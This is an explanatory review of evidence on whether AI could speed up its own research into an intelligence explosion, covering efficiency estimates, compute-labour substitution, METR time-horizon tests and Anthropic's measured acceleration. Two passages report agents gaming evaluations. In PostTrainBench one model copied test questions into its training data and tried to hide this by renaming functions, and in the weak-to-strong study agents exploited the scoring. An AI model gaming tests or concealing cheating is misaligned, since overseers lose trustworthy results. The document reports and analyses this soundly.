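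*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a third method, based mainly on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a company needs to run a model of a given ability. This determines how many automated researchers the company can have. Combining one estimate of inference efficiency with three of training efficiency, the paper finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. These figures give the r of 1.07 used in its simulations, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

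### How fast software has improved

Estimates of efficiency growth, the numerator of the fraction, also vary a lot. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than the threefold rate Genewein and colleagues give for the same task. Hernandez and Brown thought 44 might be a serious underestimate, because the comparison starts only once a system can do the task and leaves out the earlier work that made this possible.

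For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long it takes to halve the compute a developer needs: 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the first figure describes training, the second comes from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of running openly available models.

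Other estimates differ more. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 in pretraining fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite an estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.9 at the first rate and 1.1 at the second. It would be 2.1 at the tenfold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues also list.

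According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better data on the rate of efficiency growth would do more than anything else to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the paper's uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion happens in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

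The rate of progress may also have changed recently, contrary to the assumption that it is steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growing compute could explain part of the acceleration, since the study measured capability rather than efficiency. Even so, an average over the past decade may not reflect the returns to research today.

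### Errors in both directions

Counts of papers miss researchers in neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, and that idea draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting all computer vision researchers would give too high a total, since much of their work has nothing to do with language. An undercount does not matter if the number of missing researchers grew at the same rate as the number counted, but nobody knows whether it did.

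Company figures have a similar gap because they leave out universities. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have. Including universities would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

Leaving out post-training probably also makes estimates of r too low. Most estimates measure only how efficiently a developer can pretrain a model, so they ignore gains from later training and better tools. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although these models cost much more to run. An estimate based on a whole company's staff count includes the people who achieved this but usually leaves out the gains they produced.

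Hardware growth biases estimates in the opposite direction, because some of the gains attributed to software may have come partly from having more chips. This is probably the most important of the errors when judging whether AI progress could explode on fixed hardware.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain piece by piece in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

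The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for encoding word order, and measured how each change affected the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most improvements reduced it by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of language model before the transformer. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

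Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If this trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformers' advantage would be several hundredfold.

A second improvement, the 2022 Chinchilla rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data, also helps mainly in large runs. It recommends increasing both equally, whereas a 2020 rule favoured larger models. The two rules give similar results at small scale and diverge as runs grow. With this change and the smaller improvements included, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

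Software progress would not necessarily fall by 88% if hardware stopped growing. A company that discovered the next transformer would still get its full benefit at the scale it already had, but that benefit would no longer grow with larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a hypothetical developer who never changes the design and simply trains larger models at the historical pace. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

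Growth of 63% a year is about 0.7 doublings, while the measured rate of progress for language models, about 2.8-fold a year, is 1.5 doublings. If larger training runs accounted for 0.7 of those 1.5 doublings, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 1. This is a rough illustration, and it may be too pessimistic because it uses a very old design as the baseline throughout. The cut is proportionally similar to the one Davidson and Houlden made to account for growing hardware, from 3 to 1.7.

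The evidence for scale dependence is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate over several orders of magnitude from very small models, and better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the difference. Their account stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which looked for a similar effect in published results and judged it negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test for the effect because its data covered too narrow a range of compute. A controlled experiment should detect such an effect more reliably than a statistical fit to models that differ in many ways at once, but the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues covers only the low end of the compute range.

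Fixed hardware might also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found algorithms that work best at large scale because they planned to train at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do. Nobody has measured how productive that search would be.

### When researchers can replace compute

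Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Even a high r would not produce an explosion if millions of automated researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Economists describe such cases with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu use this one:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits research effort. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on both.

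| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | 250,000× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 24× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, compute's share of research spending reduces the effective value of r, which is why Ho and Whitfill warn that all their estimates might fall by two thirds. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Adjusting for other costs raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use a figure in between, which reduces an r of 1.89 to 0.63.

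If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

Even if compute limits how fast software progress can go, that limit can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

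Such a ceiling would matter much more at the top of the claimed range than at the bottom. If software progress jumped at once to 30 times its recent pace of half an order of magnitude a year, and discoveries then got harder at the rate Davidson and Houlden assume (β = 0.25), a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six months and a ten-billionfold improvement would take more than 35 years.

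### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover various parts of the period from 2014 to 2024 for these companies. The main analysis uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

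The first version of their model uses labour and raw compute as inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

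The two versions disagree because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Leading models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose even relative to wages. Labour's share of spending fell in both versions. If the relevant price is that of compute, this implies that companies were replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper, but if it is that of experiments, it implies that companies were paying more for them because they could not do without them.

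The second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run constant. An input that doesn't change with prices will tend to look irreplaceable, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

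A later estimate of OpenAI's spending is also very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis estimating that only 10% of the company's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs, and 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A different ratio would change the results if it had varied over time, but not if it had stayed constant.

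Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar. But in the last row, σ is below 1 even for raw compute, so changing how they calculate prices is enough to turn substitutes into complements. The data have too few observations and too many estimated inputs to show whether limited compute would stop an explosion. The study's main contribution is identifying that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

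### Stretching a fixed stock of compute

Davidson thinks that better researchers could get much more out of the same chips. The paper he wrote with Chan and colleagues lists several ways to do this. Researchers could extrapolate better from small experiments, use more efficient software to run experiments with less compute, switch to approaches that need less of it, or find improvements that need no experiments at all.

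The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this point compelling when a reader raised it, and moved further towards thinking that σ for raw compute is above 0.83. But he accepted that the point is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number may have changed much less, because companies' compute and their largest models grew together.

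Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting results at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale using only tiny models, because they trained at several sizes and compared the trends. Testing a single small size would have missed most of the gain. The 2020 rule for dividing compute also came from runs at a range of sizes, but it extrapolated poorly because the runs were too small and the count left out some parameters. The error was hard to see at that scale and wasted compute in larger runs.

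Automated researchers might do this more carefully, but current systems are not good at it. In *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), a test of AI systems on machine-learning research, five agents divided a limited compute budget among experiments of different sizes on language-model pretraining problems. They generally did worse than when they had a fixed number of full-size runs. Systems that could replace the whole research staff would presumably have better judgement.

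Using less compute per experiment is the most promising of Davidson's routes. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, such gains don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they improve the experiments and the largest training runs equally.

But that assumes the company keeps its largest runs at full size. If software became four times as efficient, the company could halve the compute in its largest run and still have twice the effective compute of the last one. Its research hardware could then run twice as many experiments of that size. Labour and experiments could therefore grow together on fixed hardware, though each new model would be a smaller improvement. Historical data can't be used to test this, because companies have been making their largest runs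 bigger.

### Experiments on the open questions

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and that experiments would now help more. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, testing whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones, and giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute to see how much they discover.

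The first matters because a company cannot discover more text the way it discovers better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data, but gave no detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this claim. They took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two.

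In Patel and Han's largest runs, which used 10^19 operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. Together they raised efficiency about 1.6-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. Patel and Han think their figure is lower partly because their runs were too small to show many of the gains in model design. Small models also benefit more from carefully chosen text, so data may account for a smaller share of the gains at the frontier.

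The implications for an explosion are unclear. Most of the collections were selected from the same web archive, and developers can get only so much improvement from a fixed archive. But Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test ways of selecting data by trial and error, so this kind of progress might speed up a lot.

Gundlach and colleagues have carried out part of the second proposal at small scale. Another possible source of data is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) notes that the contest's long list of contributions gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into each gain. Everyone uses the same hardware, which avoids the confounding that affects most estimates of r. But a result for one small model might not hold for large ones.

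There is no sign that anyone has run the randomised trial. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run such trials. In September 2026, they and their co-authors on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* were still asking AI companies to run them, and warned that they would be expensive. They suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

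## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Past data on AI research show what human researchers achieved, but an intelligence explosion would require AI systems that can replace those researchers. Evaluators test for this ability by giving AI systems research tasks and comparing their results with those of skilled people.

### Time horizons

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

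P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and a and b are fitted to the system's results. The time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, where log t = a/b.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI system works on it. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

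By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure what AI systems could do. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take people. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

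METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026 on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

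The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

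Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth is therefore less impressive than it looked. The effect matters less for recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

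### Extrapolating to months-long projects

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A simple calculation from METR's November figures gives a similar date. The table starts from 27 hours, with 167 working hours in a month. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025.

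| Project length | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Three months | 4.2 | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| Six months | 5.2 | June 2028 | December 2029 |

If the starting horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the faster column would move by only about four months. The assumption that the tasks resemble real research matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the answers. The people who set the human times were new to each task, like recent hires, whereas a researcher several months into a project relies on what they have learned from it. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

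The extrapolation is also for a 50% success rate. A company that wanted to hand over a six-month project would probably want a higher one, or an easy way to recognise failure before the work was finished.

The trend also does not show that progress is already accelerating in the way an explosion requires. METR compared several curves in March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than hyperbolic growth. Horizons have grown faster since then, but this could reflect a one-time increase in the growth rate, for example from reasoning models. Longer horizons also come partly from larger training runs, and a company with fixed hardware could not keep expanding those.

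### Training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training from start to finish. This stage of AI development turns a model that has only learned from a large body of text into one that follows instructions and answers questions well. *PostTrainBench* gave agents a small model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark on which to improve its score, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agents had to find data, write the training code and choose the method themselves. The test paired each of four such models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, writing, health advice and the use of software tools.

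The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The same models scored 51.1% when post-trained by their developers. Much of the agents' gain came from easy improvements, since models that haven't been post-trained often fail by giving answers in the wrong format. Showing the models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%.

The agents did better on narrow goals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The agent had only one benchmark to improve, while Google had trained its model for many purposes. But the agent also used far less compute than the thousands of chip-hours companies use for post-training.

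Nearly all the agents' work used supervised fine-tuning, a standard method in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents mostly adjusted the data and settings instead of trying new approaches. More time would not necessarily have helped, since many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up and Claude Opus 4.5 made little further progress after five.

Some AI systems also cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most flagged violations, 12 in 84 runs. In some of these runs it copied test questions into the training data, and in one it tried to hide the copying by renaming functions. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, but their AI judge could have missed other violations. A company that relied on automated researchers would have to catch such cheating, or it could mistake a false gain for progress and build on it.

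The 23.2% score is from March 2026, up from 9.9% for a model released about six months earlier. It is already out of date. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that improved results by giving agents a more structured way to plan, prepare data and learn from earlier attempts.

### Solving a research problem

Agents have had more success on weak-to-strong supervision, the safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum.

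The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student performs no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model use.

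The agents had advantages besides skill. They could start from the humans' code, submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, and work much longer in total. But they cost only about $22 per agent-hour, and a company with enough compute could run many more copies. On this problem, the agents turned compute into research results far more effectively than the two people had with existing methods.

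The results carried over to other problems to varying degrees. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data. The best method worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, and they left some alternatives untried.

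People also helped by giving each agent a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own answers, and progressed more slowly. This convergence is an early sign of the duplicated work that Trammell wants to measure. Import AI (2026) called proposing directions the only meaningful human role left in the research.

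People also built the test. The agents kept finding ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the agents could pick it and ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues therefore had to keep the mathematics and programming tasks out of the main competition. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

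### A paper that passed peer review

The *AI Scientist*, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers, covers more of the research process. It generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes a paper on the results. Its developers described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues note that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

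The developers submitted three papers, with the organisers' agreement, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, but the developers withdrew it as planned. The paper reported a negative result about a way of training neural networks to generalise.

Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They had also chosen the three from a larger set, so people did some of the selecting. The experiment shows that a system could take a modest project from idea to finished paper in 2025, but a paper can satisfy reviewers without helping to improve the next AI system.

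### Trials with human developers

An AI system that can't finish a project alone may still make people faster. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models probably speed developers up substantially, but a follow-up trial could not measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many developers had also begun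 running agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

METR has since piloted a design that avoids part of this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants couldn't hold back favourable tasks, because there was only one. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But it covered only one task with an easily measured result, and recent models have improved most on that kind of work.

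### From tasks to a research programme

Training AI systems to choose research directions is harder than training them on work with checkable answers, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the capability measures it studied, and these were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

METR's latest tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness is serious if designing evaluations is the new bottleneck, as Wen and colleagues believe. It may not last, though, because Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

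*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can handle in real research. He estimates that the task lengths implied by benchmark scores at 80% reliability are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work. If that gap stayed constant, it would equal about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

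Because of the Baumol effect, a large speed-up on one task can still mean a small one for a whole company. If coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. The other 60% of the time is spent on things like waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next, which coding tests don't measure.

No public test has included a full cycle in which an AI system builds a successor that is better at AI research than it is. In *PostTrainBench* and the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents trained models far smaller than themselves, and none of those models then took over the research. *RSI-Dojo* comes a little closer, because its developers train a model on post-training tasks so that it improves at post-training. To measure the feedback loop, an experimenter would need to let AI systems build several successive generations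 and record how long each took and how much it improved on the last. With leading models, each generation could require a training run of several months. Small models would be much cheaper to train, but they would first have to be good enough at research to build their own successors.

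## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones, so their internal records are the most direct evidence available of the feedback loop. Outsiders rarely see those records. The most detailed review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model access, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

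METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

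A doubled pace of progress falls well short of a thousandfold scaleup in a year. The table converts METR's figures into yearly growth, assuming that effective compute previously grew tenfold a year and that each tenfold gain adds the same number of points to the index.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Growth in effective compute over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1× | 13× |
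| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 25× |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× | 79× |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9× | 790× |
| Needed for 10^3 | 3× | 1,000× |
| Needed for 10^10 | 10× | 10 billion× |

Even the highest figure falls slightly short of 10^3. Anthropic's chip supply also grew during this period, whereas a software explosion would have to happen without such growth.

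The conversion is imprecise, but a separate calculation roughly agrees with it. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues found that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's public index. If the two indices are comparable, 15 points a year is about 3.4 doublings of software efficiency, or roughly tenfold growth, and 29 points a year is about 87-fold growth.

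METR offers two possible reasons why the speed-up is only 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That matches the figure Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used to update their forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

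Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and that its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. It also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

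The assessment still deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, because METR could state its main conclusions freely and had not expected this result. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### A steeper line or a single jump

The index might have risen faster because of one unusually good model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model belonged to a new, larger tier. If so, progress could return to a slower pace once compute was back on trend.

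The public models' scores alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which kept improving after the jump. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

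These explanations have different consequences for the following year, because a jump adds a fixed number of points once, while a steeper slope keeps adding them. But growth is super-exponential only if the slope keeps rising, and one year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to show that.

The pace would not have to rise much further for effective compute to grow 10^3-fold in a year, the bottom of the claimed range. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled smoothly over the next 12 months, it would average about 2.9 times the old rate, and effective compute would grow about 770-fold, close to 10^3. For 10^10, the pace would have to double nearly four times within the year and finish at about 29 times the old rate.

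### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

Her first step separates software from hardware. If training compute has not sped up, software has to supply all the extra speed. If overall progress is g times as fast and software supplied a share w of earlier growth, measured in orders of magnitude, then:

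software speed-up = 1 + (g − 1)/w

When g is 2, software must improve 3 times as fast if it used to supply half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next she separates labour from the compute used for experiments. She assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so more of one can always make up for some shortage of the other. If AI speeds up only the labour, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. If compute had two thirds of the weight instead, the uplift would be the cube, or 8 to 27.

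The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute were just enough to keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months at that pace, but calls the figure very uncertain.

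A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many staff. It is as if each researcher could think, read, write and talk ten times as fast.

Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates, assuming that software previously accounted for half of overall progress.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, two thirds of the weight on compute |
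|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 22× |
| 2.9× | 4.8× | 23× | 111× |

By the same calculation, the thousandfold claim needs a much larger gain. If hardware kept growing as before, 10^3 in a year would require software to improve five times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 25. For 10^10, software would have to improve 19 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 360. These figures do not account for discoveries becoming harder to make. Full automation might provide an uplift of that size, since Davidson and Houlden's formula implies that it would make software progress about 15 times as fast, although they chose a median of 8.

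### Checking the uplift

Cotra's estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. The sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

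People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the extra output may be work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

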